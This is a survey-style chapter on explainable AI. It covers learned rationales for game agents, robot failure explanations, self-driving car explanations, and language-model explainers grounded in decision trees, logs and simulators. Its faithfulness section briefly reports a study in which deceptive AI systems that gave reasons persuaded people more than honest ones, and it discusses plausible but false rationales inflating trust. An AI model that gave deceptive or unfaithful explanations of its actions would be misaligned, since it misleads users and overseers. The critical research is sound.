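Every program described so far used wording that somebody had written for it, whether a template, a phrase for a predicate or the name of a node. For *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) instead recorded players explaining their moves in a video game and trained a neural network to produce similar sentences for any position in the game. These explanations, called rationales, justify an action as a person would, but they need not describe how the agent actually decided.

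### Translating a game position into English

The game was Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, hopping from log to log. The frog can move up, down, left or right, or stand still. A program can learn to play by reinforcement learning, but the expected returns it learns are no easier to understand than the delivery robot's 11 and 5.5.

Translation programs of the time learned from pairs of matching sentences in two languages, without anyone writing a dictionary. Ehsan and colleagues treated a game position and a move as a sentence in one language, and the player's spoken reason as its translation into English. They used an encoder-decoder, a network with one part that reads and one that writes. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version, which works as follows.

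1. **Write out the board.** Each square becomes a symbol for whatever is on it, such as a car, a log or empty road. The program puts the symbols in a row and adds the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left.
2. **Read it.** The encoder takes the symbols one at a time. After symbol xᵢ it computes a list of numbers hᵢ = f(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), so each list also carries information about the symbols before it.
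3. **Decide where to look.** Before each word, an attention mechanism gives every position in the row a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum c = Σ αᵢhᵢ goes to the decoder. If the next word is likely to name an obstacle, a nearby car might get most of the weight.
4. **Pick a word.** From c, the previous word and its own running list of numbers, the decoder computes a probability for every word it knows. It picks one and returns to step 3, until it picks a marker for the end of the sentence.

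Training adjusts the network to make the player's own words more probable. For a move to the right, the trained network generated an explanation about having "cars to the left and in front of me" and needing to avoid them.

The network receives the board and the move but not the expected returns that led the agent to make it, so it would produce the same sentence for any agent or person that made the same move from the same position. Ehsan and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the method works with any agent whose states and actions a program can write out as symbols. But without the expected returns, the sentence can match the agent's decision only if the agent and the players react to the same things.

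### Learning to reproduce a grammar

In the first study, 12 players on three continents thought aloud as they played, then matched their transcribed remarks to their moves, which gave 225 moves with reasons. To get more examples, with known right answers, the researchers turned the remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences and determines when each one applies. The grammar produced a sentence for every possible combination of position, move and resulting position. The researchers set aside a fifth of the examples under each rule for testing and trained the network on the rest. They blanked out 30% of the rows on each board so that the network could not memorise the boards.

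A sentence can be right without matching the expected one word for word. The program therefore used BLEU, a score for the word sequences that two texts share, to find the most similar sentence in the grammar, and checked whether that sentence came from the right rule. The table gives the share of correct matches on three maps.

| Map filled with obstacles | Network | Always the most common rule | Random sentence |
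|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The network clearly learned when a sentence fits. But it was learning to reproduce a grammar that already chose the right rule every time, so the grammar itself would have been a better way to get explanations of Frogger. The test also could not show whether a network can learn from people's own words, which are much messier.

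Ehsan and colleagues then asked 53 people to imagine that they were trapped in a dome and depended on robots to fetch food. Three robots made identical moves across a version of Frogger redrawn with boulders and lava. One gave rationales, one announced its actions ("I will move right") and one displayed the numbers behind its choices. People ranked the rationales as most satisfying, then the announcements, then the numbers, and all differences were significant. One participant said that the robot that gave rationales felt like a friend, while another complained that it talked too much.

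The other two robots in this ranking were weak comparisons, since neither gave any reason in words. Even so, a larger study only partly replicated the result. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, had 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI rank the same three types of robot on five qualities. The students preferred the robot that gave rationales on all five. The second group, the kind of people the method was meant for, ranked it significantly higher for friendliness than the robot that only announced its actions. They showed no significant preference between the two for confidence, understandability, intelligence or willingness to give the robot a second chance.

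### Sixty players and two views of the board

For the 2019 study, the researchers dropped the grammar and collected more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and switched on the player's microphone. Speech recognition transcribed the reason, and players could correct the text, reuse a reason for a repeated move and review everything at the end. The researchers did not clean the transcripts themselves, and some errors remained. One generated sentence is about what to do if "the law" goes to the right of the screen, evidently because speech recognition had transcribed "log" as "law".

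They trained two generators. The local one received the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, about as much as a reinforcement-learning agent needed to play well. The other received the whole board, with a 20% chance that any square would be replaced by a dummy value, which discouraged the network from relying on coincidences. Their reasons differed noticeably:

| Move | Local view (paraphrased) | Whole board (paraphrased) |
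|---|---|---|
| Up | The path ahead was clear, so it was safe to go forward | I went forward after making sure that the truck wouldn't hit me |
| Right | There were cars to the left and in front | I wanted to be nearer the centre, to have more time to react to cars from either side |
| Down | I had to go back so as not to fall off | The middle log was not going to arrive in time |

In the first of two tests, 128 people watched five moves, each with three reasons. One reason came from a generator, the local one for half the people and the whole-board one for the others. Another was picked at random from the recordings, and the third was a human reason that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move. People rated each reason on four five-point scales: whether it gave them confidence in the frog's ability, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The generated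 reasons scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four scales and lower than the best human ones. Random reasons are a low baseline, as the researchers acknowledge, because they may mention a car that isn't there. The scale for seeming human was also ambiguous, because some people took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a computer.

In the second test, 65 other people compared the two generators directly. The counts add up to 63 for each question.

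| Question | Local view | Whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you prefer after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you prefer after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

People who favoured the whole-board reasons thought those reasons showed planning. One said that knowing what the agent "was planning to do ahead of time" would help catch its mistakes.

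The moves given to the generators came from human players, not an agent, so the study could not test whether a reason was faithful to an agent's decision. If an agent had made the moves, the local reasons would have been more likely to be faithful. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) note in *Human-centered Explainable AI* that the local view matches what their agent considers, while the whole-board generator can use information that the agent doesn't. A truck five squares away cannot influence an agent that sees three squares in each direction, but a whole-board reason may still cite it. About three-quarters of the participants preferred the generator that could mention things such an agent would never have seen, and they took the extra detail as a sign of foresight.

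### What a helper needs to hear

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) adapted the translation network to a task where someone has to act on the explanation, so a wrong one has consequences that a wrong rationale for a frog's jump does not. Their simulated robot carries objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and when it gets stuck, a person without technical training has to work out why. They doubted that rationales learned from non-experts would help, because several failures look the same from outside. For example, a robot that does not pick up a milk carton may be unable to reach it or unable to see it.

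They first tested what an explanation should contain, using sentences written by hand. The four versions for an object hidden behind another were roughly as follows.

| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| Last success and failed action | The robot finished scanning here but could not find the object. |
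| All three | The robot finished scanning here but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

Participants diagnosed six failures without help and then twelve more with one type of explanation, or with none. Each time, they named the cause and chose a remedy. Das and colleagues analysed data from 70 people, after excluding ten who had got everything right before hearing any explanation. Explanations with context improved diagnosis significantly more than either no explanation or the failed action alone. For choosing a remedy, they were significantly better only than no explanation, although an earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), found them better than the failed action alone as well. In the studies by Thielstrom and LeMasurier, people also needed the reason for the failure, not just the name of the failed step.

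The evidence for mentioning the last success is weaker. Explanations that included it did better than no explanation, but the rest of the sentence may account for the improvement. Das and colleagues still chose the version with all three parts, which improved diagnosis most, and trained a network to generate it.

The encoder reads the names of the objects near the robot. The program then adds distances, speeds and the status of each of the robot's seven actions (0 for active, 1 for completed, −1 for failed), and the decoder writes the sentence. The important difference from Frogger is that the researchers caused each failure in the simulation and labelled it with its true cause, so nobody had to guess at a reason for the training sentences.

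After training on kitchen scenes, the networks produced exactly the right sentence in 81.81% of cases in an office with different objects. Some of their other sentences gave the wrong cause, for example by confusing an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others. A helper who believed such a sentence would probably try the wrong remedy.

In a second study of 41 people, the network's explanations improved diagnosis significantly over no explanation. Their effect on the choice of remedy just missed significance (p = 0.06), while the handwritten explanations had a significant effect (p = 0.04). Das and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are equally effective, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. They had also trained ten networks and used the one that did best on the office scenes shown in the study,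 so it might have made more errors in another office.

The network is best seen as a diagnostic tool because its main contribution is identifying the cause from raw measurements. With six possible causes, it needs only a few kinds of sentence, and templates could have supplied the wording. The approach works only where somebody can supply the true causes for training.

### Tying the words to where the car looks

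Nobody can supply the true causes of a neural network's actions when it drives a car. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) looked inside the network for a partial substitute. They distinguish rationalisations, which justify an action afterwards, from introspective explanations, which depend on the system's internal state. They argue that rationalisations may help people accept a car but are less helpful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

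Their controller takes the last four images from a camera behind the windscreen and divides the view into 240 regions. An attention mechanism gives each region a weight, and the controller computes acceleration and change of course from the weighted sum of the regions' features and the car's recent motion. A region with a weight of zero cannot affect the result. A second network then writes a description and a reason, such as that the car slows down because the light is red. Kim and colleagues built three versions of it:

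- **Strong alignment.** The writer receives the same weighted sum as the controller, so it looks exactly where the controller looks.
- **Weak alignment.** The writer has its own attention weights, but training penalises it when they differ from the controller's.
- **Rationalisation.** The writer has its own weights and no penalty.

With controller weights αᵢ and writer weights βᵢ, the penalty is

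Σ αᵢ log(αᵢ / βᵢ)

multiplied by a constant that sets its importance. Suppose there are only three regions, a traffic light, a parked car and the sky, and the controller gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the writer uses the same weights, every logarithm is zero and so is the penalty. If it uses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so that it mostly looks at the sky, the penalty is 0.7 × log 7 − 0.1 × log 7, or about 1.17.

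In one example, the controller was attending to the vehicle in front. The aligned versions gave the slow car ahead as the reason, while the rationalisation did not mention that car and gave a right turn as the reason instead.

The training text still came from people watching other people drive. Kim and colleagues hired annotators who knew US driving rules to watch 77 hours of video and, in the role of driving instructors, write down separately what the driver was doing and why. The resulting dataset, BDD-X, covers more than 26,000 actions in 6,984 videos. Its reasons are observers' guesses about human drivers, and the researchers point out that there was no way to get reasons from the controller itself. The 2024 review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* lists later datasets that build on BDD-X, including one that focuses on the objects that influence a decision.

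Judges rated the sentences for 250 clips, and a sentence counted as correct if at least two of three judges thought so.

| Version | Correct reasons | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Strong alignment | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Weak alignment | 66.0% | 93.5% |

All three versions could describe the driving, but each gave a wrong reason about a third of the time. The differences are tiny, since two percentage points is five clips. Automatic comparisons with the annotators' sentences favoured alignment more consistently. But both tests measured agreement with people watching the road, so neither could show which version was most faithful to the controller. Strong alignment, the version most closely linked to the controller, came last with the judges. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may look at places where a stop sign could be, which is sensible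 for driving but makes it harder for a network to name the reason for an action. If so, strong alignment scored lower because it followed the controller too closely.

Alignment also ties the explanation generator only to the regions the controller attended to, not to how the controller used them, so the same attention weights could produce a sentence about a green light or one about a red light. A region with a high weight may not have affected the driving. An earlier method by two of the researchers tests which regions affect the driving and removes the rest, which cut the highlighted area by about 60%, but they left applying it here to future work. Concentrating the attention on fewer regions improved the explanations but made the driving slightly less accurate. At the setting used for the human ratings, the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

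### Does a rationale have to be true?

Ehsan and colleagues defend rationales by comparing them to the way people explain themselves. People often have no access to the causes of their own behaviour and make up a plausible reason when asked, yet others still learn something about them from it. Rationales are also quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand. In the 2017 paper, the researchers accept that rationales need not reflect the agent's decision process, require only that rationales give "some amount of insight into what the agent is doing", and recommend adding other methods where accuracy matters.

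A network that does not use the policy can still give some insight of this kind. "A truck is coming" is useful to someone who can't see the road, whether or not the agent reacted to the truck. The comparison with people is less convincing for the decision itself. I can learn something from my neighbour's made-up reason partly because we are similar, and what would move me would probably move my neighbour too. But Ehsan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning agents do not learn to play Frogger as people do.

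Critics worry that people may trust such rationales without good reason. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) objects that the rationales are not guaranteed to be correct, can even contradict the system's decision, and would require lay users to learn how far to trust them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. It grants that a fluent rationale can usefully suggest a possible reason or a hypothesis, but holds that it should be credited only as a rationale, not as an explanation of the decision. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that text that looks like careful reasoning can raise trust without justifying it.

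Experiments support this worry only under some conditions. The 2017 paper raised the question of how inaccurate a rationale could be before people lost confidence, and Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) partly answer it in *What Did My Car Say?*. They showed 232 people simulated trips in a self-driving car. Each trip came in three versions with identical, faultless driving: one with an accurate explanation, one with a wrong reason, and one in which both the reason and the description of the action were wrong. The false explanations lowered trust in good driving instead of creating unfounded trust. Average confidence in the car's driving was 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 when the reason was wrong, and 2.84 when both parts were wrong, according to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025).

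These people could see the road, however, and most adults can tell when a car has not stopped for a pedestrian. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people who had no way to check the answers judged news headlines and trivia with the help of an AI system, and deceptive systems that gave reasons were more convincing than honest ones. Listeners usually cannot check a false claim about why an agent acted either. The story about the delivery robot's battery and a whole-board reason about a distant truck would both fit everything an observer can see.

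*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared a robot that explained its moves in a game with one that only announced them. People found the explaining robot more human-like and lively, but no more competent, intelligent or likeable.

Accurate information can still mislead people. In *The Who in XAI*, the third robot displayed its actual expected returns as unlabeled numbers, and nobody could have worked out from them why it moved. Both groups nevertheless put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and the AI students ranked this robot as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions. Some of the students couldn't make sense of the numbers but thought they would be able to act on them later. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) call such effects pitfalls because they mislead people even though nobody intended to deceive them.

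The Frogger studies measured what people liked and how confident they felt, so none of them tested whether a rationale can be useful without being true. The clearest evidence of usefulness in this line of work comes from Das and colleagues, who measured whether people found the fault, but their training sentences gave the real cause. Liking may be enough for a listener who only wants company from a robot, but the critics have the stronger case when the listener has to repair the robot or decide whether to rely on it.

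Ehsan and Riedl have moved partly towards their critics' position. In 2020 they questioned whether an explanation should always encourage people to accept what a system does, and proposed that it should sometimes prompt reasonable scepticism. A year later they suggested letting users explore "what if" questions, so that they think about a decision instead of just accepting the reason given for it. Answering such a question truthfully would require running the agent on the changed board, which the translation network never does.

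## Language models that write the explanation from logs and surrogate models, 2023 to 2026

A large language model can write rationales like those for Frogger without a corpus of recorded reasons, so the problem is now what to put in the prompt. If the model receives only a situation and an action, it tends to explain why a sensible agent would act that way, which may not be why this agent did. Researchers therefore add information about the agent, such as its logs, rules that imitate its policy, or simulation results. In these systems the language model is separate from the agent, unlike in systems where a language model explains its own choices.

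### Putting a decision tree in the prompt

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) bases its explanations on a surrogate model, a simple, readable model trained to imitate the agent's policy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues published earlier versions of the method in 2023 as *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* and *Understanding Your Agent*. Their main test is a simulated search-and-rescue task in a 20-room building, where an engineer removes rubble and a medic rescues victims. The method has four steps.

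1. Fit a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the state that ends in an action, to records of what the agent did. Then let the tree choose the moves, note what the agent would have done in the states the tree gets into, and fit the tree again. This procedure, DAgger, is needed because one wrong move can take the tree into situations that the agent's own records don't cover.
2. For the state in question, follow the tree from the top to the chosen action and keep only the questions met on the way, with their answers. This is the decision path.
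3. Use templates to turn each answer into a line of text, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".
4. Put the path and the action into a prompt, along with a description of the task, a note on how to read the path, and three sample explanations written by an expert.

Formally, the first step looks for the tree π̂ with the lowest expected error:

π̂ = arg min E[L(s, a, π)]

where s is a state, a is the agent's action in it, and L is the penalty when the tree π chooses something else.

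The path in one of the sample explanations has 32 lines, most of them about rooms without rubble or rooms that the engineer is not in. The expert explains that the engineer moves east because room (2, 2) contains rubble, which it probably wants to remove. Like the expert, the language model has to select the relevant lines and infer a purpose that the path doesn't mention. The task description also has to correct some of the model's assumptions. For example, GPT-4 treated rubble as an obstacle, which it isn't in this task.

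### When two strategies fit the same move

Some agents in the test search every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone, while others clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them. Zhang and colleagues wrote these policies by hand, so they knew each agent's true strategy. In some states, both strategies lead to the same move and differ only at the next one. GPT-4 explained 20 such moves for each strategy, and a human expert marked the explanations.

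| Information about the agent | Correct strategy, rescuing agent | Correct strategy, searching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Current state and samples of earlier behaviour | 60% | 0% |
| Current state only | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that an agent in a rescue task was trying to rescue people. With only the current state, this is a reasonable guess, because the state and the move fit both rescuing and searching. Even a much better model could not tell the two apart from that prompt. The samples did contain some evidence of the agent's habits, but GPT-4 did not use it. The decision path of a searching agent consists mostly of questions about which rooms it has explored, which shows that it is ignoring the rubble it can see. A third kind of agent followed a fixed route and ignored everything. GPT-4 recognised this in 80% of cases with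 the path, 5% with the samples and never with the state alone.

The prompts in the rescue task differed in more than the path. Only the prompt with the path included a warning that the agent might not act optimally. It also described the situation in sentences, while the other two used rows of ones and zeros to save space. These differences may explain some of the gap, though GPT-4 could not have worked out which strategy the agent was following from the warning alone.

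In the ambiguous states, the explanations based on paths named the searching agent's specific goal correctly only 35% of the time. A typical one correctly identified the agent's strategy as exploration but gave the wrong room as its destination.

These results already appear in *Understanding Your Agent*, so they describe GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Zhang and colleagues later added GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, all far weaker than the best models of 2026, and had GPT-4o rank the explanations. Explanations based on paths came first in most comparisons. In the game Pac-Man, however, GPT-4's explanations from the state alone ranked as the most correct 40% of the time, compared with 32% for those based on paths. The state in that game has only 13 yes/no facts, so a path leaves out little that could distract the model.

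### Better predictions and unnoticed errors

Zhang and colleagues recruited 29 participants, mostly university students, to test whether the explanations help people. In one task, each participant watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from the language model given a path, the model given samples of behaviour, templates that listed the path as text, or a human expert.

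Participants predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with the sample-based ones, the templates or no explanation. The odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times as high, depending on the comparison (the paper's main text and appendix differ on which figure belongs to which comparison). Predictions were not significantly better with the expert's explanations than with the path-based ones, but too few answers differed between the two kinds to show that they are equally good.

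People predicted less well with the templates, even though the templates contained the same facts and no hallucinations. This is the best evidence that the language model contributes something. The model picked out the few lines that mattered and drew a conclusion about the agent's purpose, so it did content selection as well as surface realisation.

In a second task, participants compared explanations in pairs and chose the more helpful one. They clearly preferred the path-based explanations to the templates, but showed no significant preference between the path-based and sample-based explanations, even though the sample-based ones were less accurate and less useful for prediction. Preferences alone would not have revealed this difference. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that the sample-based explanation did not match the agent's strategy, but said they liked it because it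 could have been true of another agent.

Participants also marked anything in the explanations they thought was false, but their marks had no significant relation to the actual hallucinations, so developers can't rely on readers to catch the errors. The false statements also had no significant effect on predictions, perhaps because most of them concerned details that did not matter for the next move, or because 29 people were too few to show an effect.

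People can also ask this kind of system follow-up questions. In one example from the first version, a medic moves towards an unexplored room and the user asks why it did not consider a victim in another room. The model replies that the medic either did not observe the victim or did not take the victim into account. Five people tried such conversations and found them helpful mainly when the agent behaved unexpectedly. The reply about the medic is risky because it draws a conclusion from something missing in the decision tree's path. A decision tree leaves out a fact whenever other facts already predict the action, even if the agent uses that fact.

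### Logs, memories and behaviour trees

Many robots already record what they do in readable form and don't need a surrogate. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that give such records to a language model. One of them, REFLECT, summarizes events using the robot's plan, camera images and sound. It checks whether each subgoal succeeded, then uses one prompt to look for a fault in the execution and another for a fault in the plan.

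A behaviour tree can also go into the prompt. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, report that LeMasurier and colleagues did this using Han and colleagues' simplified form of the tree. But a tree in the prompt does not guarantee a correct answer, as the two small models used to explain the memory exercise showed.

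Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, made the model's task easier by giving it a short text that contained only the cause of an event and its circumstances. They could then study how much to tell someone who has heard part of the explanation before. Their program keeps a list of what each user has learned, such as that the robot cannot reach every object on the table. It estimates the probability that the user still remembers an item after time t as

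P = e^(−λt)

where λ sets how fast people forget. A first prompt writes a full explanation. If the program finds related items in the user's list, a second prompt shortens the explanation and refers to what the user already knows.

In simulated conversations about a kitchen robot and a hospital robot, the best version shortened explanations of familiar topics by 39% after a week and 26% after a month, but explanations of new topics by only 3 to 4%. When Gebellí and colleagues put everything the user knew into a single prompt, the model shortened explanations of new topics by 65% after a week, almost as much as those of familiar ones. The irrelevant knowledge made it leave out details that the user had never heard. A manual check of a tenth of the texts found them truthful, which Gebellí and colleagues attribute to the carefully prepared input. No real users took part, so it isn't known whether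 the shorter explanations were still clear.

### Comparing plans with an ontology

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and relations, with rules for inferring new facts from known ones. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used one to compare 18 runs of a task in which a person and a robot inspect the cases of 12 computer drives. For each run, their program records the number of inspections, the total time, and how often the robot was unsure and left a case to the person.

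The program also classifies each run as typical or atypical. For each of the three properties, it sorts the 18 values, finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of them (13 values), and calls the values in that range typical. A run is typical only if all three of its values are typical. As many as 15 of the 18 runs could therefore be called atypical, which few listeners would expect.

An older program turns the resulting facts into text, but the text is long and awkward, with phrases like "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". The researchers gave each text to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and asked it to shorten and simplify the text while keeping the meaning. The table shows the averages for all 153 pairs of runs. Readability is the Flesch score, which is higher for shorter words and sentences.

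| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Readability before | Readability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 |

One bad failure does not show in the averages. For one pair at the highest level of detail, the original had 4,876 words and the model's version had 941, which would take about six minutes to read aloud. The model's version listed almost every difference in bullet points, and its readability score was −147, far worse than the original's −18. The next-worst explanation scored 56, so this failure was rare, but a system that speaks to people would need a limit on length.

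The evidence that the new text kept the original meaning is weaker than the evidence on length. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured how similar the words of the two texts were, ignoring word order, and got averages between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. On this measure, "Plan X is shorter than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than Plan X" would score a perfect 1 despite contradicting each other. The ontology ensures that the facts given to the model are consistent, but testing the output would require checking each fact in the new text.

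### Sending the question to the right explainer

HEXAR, built by Love and colleagues, gives each part of a household robot its own explainer. A language model explains faults in the robot's plans and, with a separate prompt, uses filtered logs to explain its navigation. A template reports when a spoken message has timed out. To explain the robot's routine for asking people for help, HEXAR uses a version of the causal search that Love and colleagues had developed for behaviour trees, and a language model then makes the result sound more natural. The fifth explainer finds the ingredient that most influenced a pizza recommendation.

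A selector decides which of the five explainers answers a question. If a skill has failed or the plan is invalid, it automatically picks the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer.

Love and colleagues staged 20 situations on a real robot, varied the task and the question, and got 180 explanations. They compared HEXAR with a version that ran all five explainers and merged their answers, and with a single model that read all the logs. The only language model used in the comparison was phi4.

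| System | Found the cause | Included a false fact | Correct cause and no false fact | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One selected explainer | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

The merged version usually contained the right cause, but it added false ones. In one test, the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR's explanation gave only this cause, while the merged version also included a false one, that the robot's plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen. Most of the false causes came from the explainer for plans, which reported faults in plans that had none. Asking a language model what is wrong with a plan may make it more likely to report a fault.

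Phi4 had done very badly on the memory exercise, where it had to search the record alone. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a small model can do well if another program finds the cause. Results for the routine that asks people for help support this, since the causal search did much better there than the single model with all the logs. The single model was competitive for navigation and planning, where HEXAR also relies on prompts.

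The selector chose correctly in 179 of 180 cases. Its one mistake came when the plan left out a trip to the living room and somebody asked why the robot had not gone there. The selector chose the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information. But each situation had a single main problem, and HEXAR as built selects only one explainer, so it would miss a second cause. Three of the researchers judged the answers themselves, though they did not know which system had produced each one.

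### Letting the model run experiments

Logs record only what happened, so they can't show what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model find out by experimenting in a driving simulator. Their system, AXIS, has four commands:

- ADD puts in another vehicle with a given start and destination.
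- REMOVE takes a vehicle out from the start of the simulation.
- WHATIF makes a vehicle perform a chosen manoeuvre at a chosen time.
- WHAT asks what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

The model receives the user's question and a description of the traffic, then picks a command. The simulator runs the changed scene with the vehicles' own driving policies, and a program turns the resulting movements and rewards into text. The model drafts an explanation, then either runs another experiment or stops. When it stops, it writes a final explanation from everything it has collected.

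If the delivery robot had such a simulator, the model could remove the cart and see the robot drive straight on. It could then make the robot wait and compare the rewards. Debrief tested a simulated pilot in a similar way, but it followed a fixed procedure for removing features, whereas AXIS has a language model choose which experiments to run. The models mostly chose REMOVE and WHATIF, the two commands best suited to finding causes.

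Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten traffic scenes. Compared with the same models without the simulator, AXIS raised the rated correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for all five models. For four of them, it also raised the accuracy of predictions about a vehicle's destination by 23%. Another language model gave the ratings and made the predictions, so the results don't show whether people would benefit. The experiments test the driving policy directly, so they are better evidence of a cause than a log is, but the language model could still draw the wrong conclusion from them. For example, REMOVE can show that a vehicle mattered but not when it mattered, because the vehicle is absent from the start.

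*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a conversational system that explains a reinforcement learning agent using several methods. The agent it explains is a neural network that controls two pumps to keep the water in a set of tanks at the right levels. When a user asks a question, one of five copies of GPT-4.1 chooses a tool. The tools can show which measurements most influenced an action, the agent's expected rewards and their timing, or what would have happened under a different course of action. A second copy explains the tool's output in words. The other three write any code needed, check that it does what the user asked and help correct it.

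The system can also interpret vague requests, such as what would happen if the controller were more conservative. It replaces the agent's sequence of actions with a smoother one:

new action now = previous new action + α × (agent's action now − previous new action)

Suppose the agent raises a pump from 5 volts to 9 volts and keeps it there. With α = 0.5, the new sequence is 5, 7, 8, 8.5 and so on, so the pump responds more gradually. With α above 1, it overreacts, as an aggressive controller would. The program simulates the new sequence and compares the results. The answer should state how the system interpreted "conservative", because the user may have meant something else, such as keeping the water well below the rim.

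GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for 96.7% of questions. This measures whether the system understood the question, not whether its explanation was correct. The copy of the model that checks the code can detect when a simulated controller doesn't match the request, but it doesn't check the final wording.

### How much a robotic guide dog should say

People who can't see their surroundings depend on a guide robot's explanations while it is moving. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested how much information a language model needs to write these explanations. Their four-legged robot led people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote comments of at most eight words to be played over a loudspeaker. Ten of the 12 participants were sighted and wore eye masks, and the other two were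 blind or visually impaired. Each participant walked the route six times, rating their trust and their satisfaction with the explanations after each walk.

| Information given to the model | Time between comments | Average satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 s | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | 3 s | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over a longer period, and planned route | 2 s | 3.26 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in satisfaction between the second and third versions was significant. Adding the route seems to help, but the study doesn't establish this. The third version changed both the amount of information and the frequency of comments, so either could account for its lower score. Sighted participants found the frequent comments excessive, but the two participants with impaired vision did not report being overloaded. Young and colleagues suggest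 that these two may have needed the extra information. The robot is meant for people with impaired vision, so the averages may favour the wrong version.

Without the route, the model sometimes had to guess where the robot was going. One comment from the first version was "Chairs detected left side, far away. Continue forward safely." The first sentence came from the camera, but nothing in the prompt supported the second. Giving the model the route did not remove all such errors, and the system sometimes announced turns that did not exist. The camera software also failed to detect walls and support beams, and some people had minor collisions with them.

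Both participants with impaired vision said they trusted the robot because it spoke definitely, and one was pleased that it "wasn't guessing", but it would sound just as definite when describing an invented turn. Across all participants, satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot were strongly correlated (0.95), but neither measured whether the comments were correct.

### When the surrogate is wrong

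Grounding makes the model less likely to invent facts, because the prompt contains the relevant ones, and less likely to attribute a conventional motive to the agent when the prompt contains evidence of a different one. Grounding does not help if the evidence is wrong.

Like Hayes and Shah's method, an explanation based on a decision tree with no data on obstacles can wrongly give the lift as the delivery robot's reason for turning back. Suppose the robot turned back at the lift on 95 of 100 trips because a cart stood there, and continued on the other five because the way was clear. The tree's most accurate prediction is that the robot always turns back at the lift, which is right 95% of the time. The language model then gives the lift as the reason. This explanation agrees with everything in the prompt, so a check for hallucinations would pass it, but it is false for all 95 trips.

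Zhang and colleagues guard against bad trees by giving an explanation only when the tree's action matches the agent's. The actions matched between 83% and 96% of the time for the search-and-rescue agents, 78% for Pac-Man and 75% for a simple navigation game. This safeguard blocks explanations of actions that the tree gets wrong, but it also leaves up to a quarter of actions unexplained, and it can't detect a tree that picks the right action for the wrong reason. For the delivery robot, it would allow the 95 false explanations and give none for the five trips on which the robot passed the lift, the only trips that could reveal the mistake.

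The hand-written agents in the rescue task were probably easier to imitate, because the tree received the kinds of facts their strategies depend on, such as rubble and unexplored rooms. A tree that imitates a neural network has the same weaknesses as hand-made predicates. It can miss a fact that nobody listed, and it can't use camera images directly.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as people manage with rough ideas about what their pets are thinking. The prediction study supports this for familiar situations, but a person who believed the explanation about the lift would no longer predict the robot's behavior well once somebody moved the cart.

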